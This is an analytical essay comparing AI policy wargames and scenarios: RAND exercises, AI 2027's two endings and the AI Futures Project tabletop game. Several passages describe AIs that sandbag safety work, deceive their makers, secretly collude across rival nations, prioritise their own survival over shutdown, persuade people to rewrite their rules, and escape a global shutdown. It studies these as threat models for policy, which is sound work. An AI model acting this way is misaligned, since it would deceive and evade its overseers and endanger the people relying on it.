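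The reasoning has some weaknesses. Sabotage also uses up access, because defenders who discover an intrusion will try to close the way in. The access the players wanted to exploit was probably among their best sources on LING MAO's capabilities and on whether Beijing had ordered the attacks. And if an AI had escaped its operators, an attack on Chinese networks might hamper the people trying to contain it. Players in RAND's rogue-AI game recognised this kind of conflict between responses and concluded that they had to identify the culprit before choosing one.

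Players of Cyber Surprise also lacked reliable intelligence about the Chinese system and did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. Not knowing about the American models may have made the situation look more desperate than it was. A president who knew that an American company was two months away from a system as good as LING MAO would have less reason to gamble right away, since the same kind of AI could soon protect American networks. The government could learn this without spying if it had the kind of working relationship with AI companies that participants in Two Moonshots asked for.

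The newsletter calls the willingness to escalate "striking" but gives no numbers, so it is hard to say how common the aggressive recommendations were. It also does not separate the players' own ideas from options that their staffs had presented. It describes the participants as a mix of RAND analysts and outside experts, with former senior national security officials in only some of the sessions.

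### From studying a claim to acting on it

In both exercises, players who expected a lasting Chinese advantage were drawn to riskier measures. In Two Moonshots, that expectation had to come from the players' own assumptions, because the scenario contained only a plan and later a company's claim. Others could reply that the plan might fail, or that a system that passed a company's test might matter little. In Cyber Surprise, players could see that China had already gained something and the United States had already lost something, so they could argue about how far the change would go but could hardly dismiss it as a boast.

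The two scenarios also differ in how dangerous it is to wait. A 12-month programme leaves some time to gather intelligence, consult companies and approach Beijing, though a few participants thought it was too little. In the other scenario, LING MAO was closing off American options day by day while attackers did damage. This probably helps to explain why players were ready to attack the system despite knowing so little about it. Their uncertainty might have been a reason to investigate first, but they were also losing the means to investigate, which can make uncertainty a reason to hurry.

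The AI in Cyber Surprise does much less than AGI would, since the scenario only requires it to be good at software. The newsletter concludes that defence planners may need to worry about such systems sooner than about superintelligence. The exercise supports a more limited point. Players could see that American access was vanishing without agreeing on a definition of AGI, so a group can feel pressure to strike even if it doesn't believe that anyone has built AGI or is about to.

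However, the scenarios differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. Cyber Surprise has a damaged economy, a threat to Taiwan and a suspect with an obvious motive, and any of these might have made players more aggressive. The players were presumably different people as well. RAND could learn more by running Cyber Surprise without the second-turn attacks, so that China only repairs its own networks. If players still recommended sabotage, the loss of access would be the more likely explanation. Another version could keep the attacks but leave American access intact.

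### Allies and disclosure

Neither exercise settled whom the United States should tell, or when. The key findings of Two Moonshots cover the American government, the companies and China, but not allies. Yet an agreement between Washington and Beijing would matter a great deal to governments that rely on American protection, and they might object if it limited American AI without their consent. If the United States instead tried to slow the Chinese programme, it would probably need allies to help restrict the supply of chips and manufacturing equipment.

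How the Americans learned of the Chinese programme also matters. In the after-action report, intelligence agencies discover that the Communist Party has decided on the programme, while in Girven's shorter account China announces it. The president could discuss an announcement openly with allies and Congress. Revealing a secret decision might expose the source, and Beijing could deny the decision. The American company's claim poses a similar problem. Publishing it might alarm Beijing before anyone had checked it, and keeping it secret would leave allies to find out later that Washington had known.

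In Cyber Surprise, players repeatedly said that governments need playbooks before such a crisis, including ones for protecting critical infrastructure, managing economic disruption and coordinating the response with allies. The players had no such agreed plan to draw on. To persuade an ally that LING MAO was shutting American agencies out, Washington might have to reveal which Chinese networks those agencies had penetrated. An ally might also hesitate to join a counterattack while the evidence against Beijing was incomplete, particularly if its own banks and factories were likely to be hit in retaliation.

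The same gap appeared in another of RAND's scenarios about China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China uses a coordinated information campaign to exploit American anger about job losses and the safety of AI, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players of Cyber Surprise proposed similar action against LING MAO. Players in the Societal Warfare Games struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks overlapped. They also thought that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate.

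Societal Warfare suggests another reason why disclosure is difficult. Players concluded that hostile narratives worked because the target population already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the narratives were convincing. A government in that position may fail to persuade its own citizens even with good evidence against China. RAND recommends that the United States and its allies investigate and attribute such campaigns jointly, which could make an accusation more credible, but it found that they still lack the mechanisms to do so.

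### A game about preventive attack

The Day After AGI exercises were not designed to identify the point at which a state would attack a rival's AI programme. RAND has developed other games that deal more directly with relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about national leaders who must bring AGI into their societies amid economic, military and cultural problems. Breakwater, which RAND introduced in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), is about the AI race between the United States and China.

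Breakwater is designed to study when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other side down, whether to protect its own lead or to stop its rival from reaching AGI first. It also examines how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect players' tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable as it unfolds. Participants in Two Moonshots raised the question of timing in discussion, and those in Cyber Surprise felt pressure over timing during the game. By April 2026, RAND had begun playing Breakwater and had published initial observations and hypotheses from the early games.

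## AI 2027, a written scenario with two endings

Unlike RAND's exercises, a written scenario can follow a crisis to its outcome. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an AI race between the United States and China from mid-2025 into the 2030s, with two endings. In one, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a coup topples the Chinese government and countries join a world government under American control.

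The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, its leader, previously worked on governance at OpenAI. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote detailed internal reports there on how a race to AGI might unfold, and left in 2024 over concerns that the company was acting recklessly. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project; Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had both worked on AI policy; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the group's material in a livelier style.

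The five writers worked forward from the present, asking at each step what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the group also runs a live exercise derived from the same work. The writers chose the moves in the story based on what they found plausible after hearing from players and experts, so the story doesn't show how often players made those moves.

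The authors wrote the first ending, Race, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote the second, Slowdown, to find the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, and found this harder. Race is therefore closer to a forecast, while Slowdown shows what they thought would have to go right. AI 2027 acknowledges that Slowdown makes optimistic assumptions about technical AI safety, and it recommends neither ending as a plan.

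### From the Chinese build-up to the vote on Agent-4

The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, which use AI to speed up their own research. *AI 2027* expresses this speedup as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI.

In mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is about six months behind. The General Secretary of the Communist Party begins to nationalise AI research. Most new chips go to a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where DeepCent's researchers will eventually live. Some Party members already talk of blockading or invading Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up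 a trained model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China must choose between stealing the present model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one, by which time OpenBrain may have locked it out. American players of Cyber Surprise had a similar problem with their access to Chinese networks.

China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, which can triple OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic research. The thieves use an insider's credentials and need less than two hours. The US president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but the zone now holds 40 per cent of China's AI computing power and has closed its external connections, so the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent is running the stolen model but advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power.

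Both governments consider using force in August 2027. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. It also prepares to give OpenBrain other American companies' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with DeepCent's 10 per cent. Diplomats outline an arms control treaty, but the administration prefers to extend its lead. In Beijing, the doves want to try harder to steal the newest weights, perhaps by physically infiltrating a data centre, while the hawks want to move against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 compared with America's 25. China approaches American diplomats about a treaty, without success.

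In September OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. There are signs, but no proof, that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. When testers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better at some safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes of the model's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo in October, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

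A committee of company leaders and officials must now decide whether OpenBrain should keep using the model. Those who want to continue argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is just two months behind. A slowdown would end OpenBrain's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

The committee votes six to four in both endings, for slowing down in one and against it in the other. Two members switching sides would change the result, and Beijing's actions before the vote are the same in both endings. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the committee's own fear of misalignment.

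### Race

In *AI 2027*, if the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November 2027 DeepCent has slipped to three months behind. The General Secretary understands that the United States could soon use AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have given him good reason to fear the AIs themselves. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause development, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop while he is winning, and the race continues.

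During 2028 the humans lose control. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, is also misaligned, and it and Agent-5 secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same claim about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories, robots and arms.

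In 2029 the two governments agree to a treaty ending the build-up. The AIs propose its main term, which is to replace both AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. The governments believe Consensus-1 will want America, China and everyone else to flourish, but it carries out a bargain between the two old AIs. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The two countries avoid war because the AIs advising both militaries would rather compromise than fight each other. This explains the peace in 2028 and 2029, but not in November 2027, when China is losing ground, has just failed to get a treaty despite a generous offer, and still has human leaders making their own decisions. If states would rather fight than submit, Beijing should be close to attacking at that point, but in the story it keeps racing.

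### Slowdown

In the other ending, OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build a less capable model whose reasoning humans can read. The United States loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable. Meanwhile, the president has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to move most of the computing power of five other American companies to OpenBrain. OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, so China expects to fall behind for good. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one.

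Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. *AI 2027* includes four ways to check compliance:

- Spying, which the other side might evade by training a model on a hidden server.
- Turning off the chips and letting inspectors confirm it. This is the most reliable method but extremely costly. A country that hid 5 per cent of its computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast, though over the years the better smuggler would gain.
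- Tamper-resistant devices that report what each chip is doing. The AIs think this could work if both countries helped design and install them.
- Lie detectors, improved by AI, for questioning officials. Politicians would be reluctant to submit to them.

The talks fail anyway, because neither government wants to look as if it has given in and neither believes the technology guarantees the other's honesty.

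By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against 150, and American cyber operations are slowing China's progress by 40 per cent. Safer-3, the newest American AI, tells the president that he can hold back and let China overtake, race until the United States can crush China, or make a deal. It warns that racing could lead to nuclear war. The president chooses to race because he thinks China may not fight and that, if it does, he can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

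In July DeepCent-2, which has been deceiving its makers, secretly contacts the latest American system, Safer-4, and offers to betray China. The two AIs divide the resources of space, giving most to the American side, and write a second treaty for the public. The White House receives an accurate account, while Beijing hears only about the public treaty. Both governments accept the public treaty.

The public treaty prevents war because it appears to give each country almost everything it wants. Chinese leaders discover the betrayal around 2030, when their AI systems sabotage the suppression of pro-democracy protests and drones help carry out a bloodless coup.

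Consensus-1 enforces the treaty in this ending too. The two countries replace their old chips in step with new ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI. If one of them broke the treaty when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. This would remove much of the temptation to cheat that wrecked late agreements in Intelligence Rising. However, it requires an AI that reliably obeys a treaty, which the authors say nobody can build today. Governments would also need to know what they had told the AI to enforce, and at least one of them is wrong about this in both endings.

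### The claim about war, a deal or surrender

*AI 2027* claims, as one of its takeaways, that "the race to ASI will end in war, a deal, or effective surrender", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It argues that the leading country will by default build up a decisive technological and military advantage, and that other countries will push for an agreement to prevent this. Without one, they may go to war rather than submit.

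The claim can hardly be false if effective surrender includes every case in which the weaker country neither fights nor signs a deal, because the three outcomes then cover every possibility. The labels also fit AI 2027's own endings badly. Slowdown ends in a deal that turns out two years later to have been a surrender by Beijing, and in Race both countries sign a deal and lose everything to the AIs. The substance of the claim is its premise that a lead in AI becomes a decisive advantage over other states, which critics can attack at several points.

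The leading country has to advance faster than its rival can copy it. In the scenario's August 2027, America's AIs make about two years' worth of algorithmic progress in a month while China's make ten months' worth, so the gap widens even if China is only two months behind on the calendar. But AI 2027 also says that no American AI project is on track to be secure against theft by states by 2027. A second theft would narrow the gap again, as in the espionage objection that Rendall and colleagues cite. In the story, American security improves just in time. OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' connections after the first theft, and the government catches the last Chinese spy in August.

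The advantage must also overcome nuclear weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House and RAND collection of papers by technology and security specialists, considers whether AGI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. If China could still destroy American cities after losing the race, it could accept second place and rely on its missiles. That outcome would be neither war nor a deal, and hardly a surrender. In the scenario, American leaders still have to reckon with Chinese nuclear weapons in February 2028, when Safer-3 is already better than top experts at nearly every cognitive task.

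In both endings, robot factories produce new weapons very quickly. In Slowdown, OpenBrain begins converting car factories in February 2028, and planners expect a million robots a month by the middle of the year. AI 2027 bases this pace on the conversion of civilian industry in the Second World War, and argues that superintelligence would make it faster. This is one of the weaker steps, since superintelligence may not greatly shorten the time needed to build machine tools or test missile interceptors. If that work takes years, the rival has time to respond.

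A leading country also has to decide how to use its lead. The essay *winning arms races*, which predates the scenario, describes a hypothetical country that gets AGI a year before China. That country might try to cripple Chinese programmes by hacking, seek United Nations approval for air strikes, share the technology with Beijing, or simply enjoy rapid economic growth until China catches up. The last option does not fit any of the three outcomes. In AI 2027, American leaders are less likely to let China catch up this way because a superhuman adviser gives them plans.

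War may also begin for reasons other than AI. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post, describes a war over Taiwan joining the wars over Ukraine and Iran, with Russia and China coordinating against the United States. In AI 2027, Taiwan matters chiefly for its chips, and Russia tries to steal a model, fails and complains. A scenario built around the AI race alone is likely to understate the chance of war if leaders have other reasons to fight.

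Both endings postpone a deal between the US and China until superintelligent AIs can negotiate one. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that a slowdown agreement does not need futuristic technology to prevent cheating. They propose giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies of both countries.

The scenario's authors also want an earlier deal. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that they recommend a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the proposal as Plan A, explain that each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify the results. About 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power sits in large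 data centres that governments could declare, and a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. The monitoring hardware would initially cost less than US$10 billion.

Plan A is a recommendation, and the same authors' forecast, AI 2027, was less hopeful. In its Slowdown ending, the monitoring devices look workable in December 2027, but the two governments still fail to agree. Plan A therefore answers the technical objection to a deal better than the political one.

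### The timetable since publication

At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates they thought equally likely to prove too early or too late, were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the scenario's timetable was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The authors considered their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and thought that the advances of 2027 could plausibly come up to five times slower or faster. In July 2025, they moved their median forecast for an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer to a year and a half later, though 2027 remained a serious possibility.

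In 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that actual progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Their later estimate was nearer 75 per cent. They could test very little of the geopolitics, because the scenario's first major government decision, the nationalisation of Chinese AI research, does not come until mid-2026. They have since reconsidered one assumption that affects the politics, that a single American company dominates. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a variant in which OpenBrain has two close American competitors.

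A slower pace would also change who makes the decisions. The vote on Agent-4 comes 30 months after publication. If the story ran at 65 per cent of its pace, the vote would fall in about February 2029, just after a new American president took office. At 75 per cent, it would fall in about August 2028, during the election campaign. In Intelligence Rising, a change of president often disrupted earlier agreements. The slower pace would also give the two governments about another year to test ways to monitor each other's data centres, and China the same extra time to improve its own chips.

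## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also runs a live game that starts inside that story and lets players depart from it. It has run the game more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. A session lasts four hours and suits eight to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

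The game opens in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen the model weights and is running its own copy. The organisers start here because it is the last point at which they consider their story close to a robust prediction. They think it unlikely that governments will intervene substantially before AI can do the work of a research engineer, or that any company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. Beyond this starting point, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, and players decide those moves in the game.

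Steven Adler, an AI researcher, described one session in June 2025 in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. A dozen people took part, with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. Two played the US president and his chief of staff, and one represented everybody who works on AI safety. In other sessions, players have represented China, Europe, America's NATO allies and the heads of AI companies. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which AI improved at the scenario's pace.

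A four-hour session therefore allows at most eight rounds, and play begins only about nine months before superintelligence. Intelligence Rising gives players a decade of story time, so they can spend several turns building trust before anyone is close to the most advanced AI. Players of the AI Futures exercise have to negotiate from the start under the conditions in which agreements usually collapsed in Intelligence Rising.

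### Somebody plays the AI

In the AI Futures exercise, one player acts as the AI, whereas in Intelligence Rising AI is something that teams build, steal or attack. The AI player can lie about what the AI is doing, make offers to one government without the other's knowledge, or behave well for as long as that is to the AI's advantage. The other players have to decide how far to rely on an AI adviser that may have its own aims.

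Adler played the AI in his session, and a dice roll determined its values. It was not evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Such an AI could be useful and pleasant to everyone until somebody proposed switching it off. The human players might consider a shutdown cautious, but it would give the AI its strongest reason to turn against them.

Adler pointed out in his account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one could probably devise better plans than any of his. A game in which a human plays the AI may therefore miss routes to power that no person would think of. It may also exaggerate the danger, because a player trying to succeed as a misaligned AI has every reason to scheme, while a real system with slightly wrong values might not.

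The AI's player sometimes has an easy job. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz describes an early run at a conference in November 2024, before the scenario came out. He played Sam Altman of OpenAI until a die roll decided that his character had lost a struggle for control of a merged American AI project. He then played Elon Musk. At one point OpenAI's leaders tried to warn the president about the safety of their AI, but the woman playing the president was busy with geopolitics and did not respond.

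Mowshowitz's main lesson was that the leaders would all end up handing decisions to their AIs. The AIs didn't need to manipulate them beyond seeming helpful and well-meaning, because any leader who refused to delegate expected to lose to rivals who did. The leaders could avoid this only by all agreeing not to delegate. Teams in Intelligence Rising refused to delay deployment for much the same reason, but in this exercise humans gave up control before anyone knew the AIs' goals.

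Humanity came out well in that run, which Mowshowitz attributes to a dice roll that made the AIs almost perfectly moral. The players agreed to a pause near the end, but he thought it was too loose to have worked, and that misaligned AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one. He believes that with the same human decisions and a different roll, the game would have ended badly. The number of good and bad endings in this exercise therefore depends partly on dice rolls.

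### Outcomes over more than 30 runs

The AI Futures Project summarises the outcomes without numbers and doesn't report how often the players signed a treaty or how often the AI took over. Most runs end with the development of superintelligence. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and leave power to the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some runs and is misaligned in others. Cyberattacks occur in every run, someone invades Taiwan in some, and a few escalate to a third world war.

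According to the description of *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, a podcast episode with Kokotajlo, many of the games end with one person taking over the world. This can happen even in a game about two great powers. If leaders delegate to AIs and one company's AIs are far ahead, whoever gives those AIs their orders can become more powerful than a president.

The cyberattacks are the least informative of these results, because the game begins just after a successful theft, in a world where both sides have an AI that excels at software. The world wars are slightly more informative, since nothing in the opening position makes them inevitable. But "a few" in some 30 runs can't be used to estimate the chance of war, even within the game, because the organisers have run different versions with very different groups. The mix of players may matter a good deal. Mowshowitz heard that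 people with something like a national security background had played once by then, and that their game was hopeful in important respects.

More runs would help only if someone recorded them in a comparable way. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the organisers looked for a developer to build a version that could eventually reach millions of players, with language models playing the other characters. That version could produce the missing counts, but language models would make most of the choices in each game, so the counts would mainly show how those models play.

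### Plan A and Optimal China

The organisers have also tried variants that change the character of one government. Someone who played two of these variants, once each, reports that the two games ended in opposite ways.

In the first variant, the American government is much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be. It leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily. In the second variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the worried and competent one, and it regards both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The companies, the safety community and Europe behave roughly as the players think they would in reality. The AIs won this run easily.

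The first variant resembles Plan A, the organisers' proposal for a verified slowdown. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) has since developed the proposal into a written scenario, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The easy win in the game only weakly supports the proposal, because the variant starts with an American government that wants a pause and knows how to get one, which is the hardest part to achieve. Semafor reports that the plan has already drawn criticism from people who want faster AI development and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. An American government that agreed with these critics would resemble the one Beijing faced in Optimal China.

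The player attributes the difference to leverage. The United States has more computing power for AI and more influence over other countries. If talks fail, it can go on to win the race, though with some risk that the AI takes over. China has no such fallback, so when the United States proposes a pause, China will accept almost any terms that leave it a share of the future. In the Plan A run, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they feared opposing the United States.

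China has little to offer when it proposes the pause. It can be ahead in safety research and put all its resources into catching up on computing power and still be in a difficult position if the American government and the leading company do not care about an AI takeover.

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is certain to win the race if there is no deal, and that a deal would give it 60 per cent of the benefits of superintelligence and China 40 per cent. A president who sees no danger in the AI would refuse the deal, because the United States would get all the benefits by racing. A president who thinks there is an even chance that the AI takes over would accept, because the expected benefit of racing is then only 50 per cent. China would sign in either case, because it gets nothing if it loses the race. On these numbers, whether there is a deal depends on how dangerous the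 president thinks the AI is. Chinese leaders' fear of AI changes what they ask for, but not what the president gives up by agreeing.

If this is right, a worried Chinese government would do best to convince Washington that the danger is real, and good safety research might help with that. Its other option is to make racing less attractive by threatening to disrupt it. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, but the player pointed out that the game starts late, which leaves China little time to act. Another suggestion after the game was to replay the variant with China pressing for a deal early. So we can't tell from this run whether China lost because its position was hopeless or because its player was too cautious.

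The comparison is also weak evidence because it rests on one player's report of one run of each variant. The AI's player draws new goals each time, so the AIs in the second run may simply have been more dangerous. China's offer of a pause fails in a similar way in the Race ending of *AI 2027*, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the same organisation produced the story and the game.

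### How the AIs won

The AI in the Optimal China run was very power-seeking but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this power-seeking because they mostly looked for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would have avoided. The AI followed the rules the companies had given it. To decide what those rules required, the players used OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how the company's models should behave.

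Much of the harm in the exercise came from AIs persuading people. Once AIs are capable enough, everyone with any influence needs an AI adviser to keep up with the others, and the AIs can use any quarrel between humans to further their own aims. Even an AI that obeys its rules and accepts correction can persuade people to rewrite the rules to suit it, after which its obedience no longer protects anyone. The player was unsure whether real AIs will be as persuasive as they are in these games.

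Under the rules the players had adopted, the AIs put principles such as human rights first and their system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever operates them, second. Physical control of the computers, and the ability to write those instructions, therefore became important during a power struggle at an American company. AIs with different instructions often came into conflict with one another. In principle there were thousands or millions of factions, but the five largest together controlled something like 90 per cent of the computing power. One company's AIs made up 20 per cent of the world's AI population at first and a little over half at one point.

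At one stage, players destroyed data centres with non-nuclear missiles, which removed much of the world's computing power and suddenly made Taiwan more valuable. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add four units a month, or 4 per cent of the total. If missiles destroy 60 units, a month's production equals 10 per cent of what remains. A government that bombs data centres to slow a race may therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

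### A shutdown that came too late

A pause was enough to save the humans in the Plan A run, but a pause has to come in time. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the blog The Real AI, describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027* and attended by well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI went rogue so openly that nobody could doubt it. The players responded as many people would hope, shutting AI down internationally by unplugging all the servers.

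This took them a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers around the world. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would find some way to rebuild its power, by hacking, by manipulating people or by a method they had not thought of. They judged that defeat would follow but did not play it through. Their judgement depends on the belief that a superintelligence with hardly any hardware could still outmanoeuvre every government.

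The players had also switched off every AI that might have helped them find the escaped one. If they had left some running, they would have been relying on systems they did not fully understand to fight it, which is the kind of trust that worried Mowshowitz. An early pause avoids this dilemma because governments can stop before any system is capable enough to survive on its own. But they would have to agree to stop on weaker evidence than the players in Washington had, because no AI would have gone rogue yet.

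Other groups have adapted the format, including the animal welfare organisation Sentient Futures, which describes its version in *AGI × Animals Wargame*. In every run, the United States and China moved towards war by the end. In the main run, which 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025, a pause agreement soon collapsed.

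## RAND's rogue-AI game and whether a common danger brings rivals together

The players in Washington who shut down AI around the world could see that an AI had gone rogue. In Robot Insurgency, another of RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants must respond to a lethal attack before anyone knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each group advised the president before and after learning who was responsible, so the runs give some idea of how news of a rogue AI changes what Americans want from China.

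### An attack without an author

The cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for infrastructure such as water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. An intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world.

In all four runs, participants discussed who was most likely behind the attack, and their advice depended on the answer. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would have to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

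The government would find it very difficult to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to help hunt an AI through both countries' networks. Waiting for better evidence was also unattractive. Participants said that if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. The US government could strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But participants doubted that it could manage a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and the government would need help from the companies that build and run them. Many of the robots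 may be imported, and if some of their makers were Chinese, the US might need China's help before it had ruled China out as the attacker.

Besides working out whether a state, terrorists or an AI was behind the attack, participants wanted to know who had built or owned the AI agents and whether the attack was intentional. An American president who mistook an AI's escape from a Chinese laboratory for a deliberate Chinese attack might start a war over an accident. To answer these questions, the government would have to analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly. Participants noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, and that the owners of the affected networks would hold much of the evidence.

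Participants knew the exercise was about AGI, which probably made them quicker to suspect an AI. Real cabinet officials have long experience of foreign hackers and would probably take longer to consider that nobody had ordered the attack.

### What participants wanted from China

By the second turn, the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible at this stage. All four groups wanted to attack the agents, with ideas ranging from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. The groups also wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care.

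All four groups said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wished the United States had already set up a back channel with Beijing on rogue AI, so that both governments would be familiar with the danger and could coordinate quickly. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A back channel that ran over ordinary networks might then fail, or carry messages forged by the agents.

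Agreement across four groups is notable, especially as two of them included current or former senior officials playing roles they knew from experience. However, the game made cooperation easy to recommend. The second briefing confirmed that AI agents were responsible, whereas a real president would probably be given only probabilities, with some agencies dissenting. Nobody played China, so Beijing could not refuse to cooperate, and a group that had wanted to mobilise around Taiwan in the first turn did not have to explain this to the Chinese a week later.

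Participants still distrusted China. They asked for ways to deter it and other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was busy with the cyberattack. Military deployments for this purpose could look to Beijing like preparations for an attack while Washington was asking for its help.

The cooperation participants wanted was also limited to containing AI agents that were already loose, which is different from an agreement to stop developing AI. In every run, at least some participants argued that defending against AI cyberattacks would probably require more AI, and they wanted plans to develop and deploy it rapidly. Helping China clean infected networks would barely set the United States back in a race to AGI, whereas a pause could lose it the lead. The exercise therefore supports the idea that rivals would want to fight an escaped AI together, but provides little evidence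 about whether they would stop racing.

Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might let participants analyse and attribute the attack quickly. If RAND allowed this in the first turn, it could see whether early attribution stops a group from mobilising against China. Another useful variant would tell participants in the second turn that an AI was responsible, but with only 70 per cent confidence.

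### How evidence of danger changes a race

Evidence of misalignment might move rival states towards cooperation before an AI escapes. One argument for this is that a misaligned AI threatens everyone, so each government gains if its rival contains one. Another is that evidence of danger makes winning the race less attractive, because the winner may not be able to control the AI it has built.

Some invented scores show how the second argument works. If the AI does what its developers want, the country that wins the race scores 100 and the loser scores 20. When both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both stop, they develop AI later and more safely, and each scores 70. If either country races and its AI is misaligned, both score zero. The table gives the average score for one government, and the last column shows how likely that government must think its rival is to stop for stopping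 to be its own better choice.

| Chance of misalignment | Race while the rival stops | Both stop | Both race | Stop while the rival races | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 70 | 54 | 18 | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 50 | 70 | 30 | 10 | More than 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 70 | 12 | 4 | More than about 14% |

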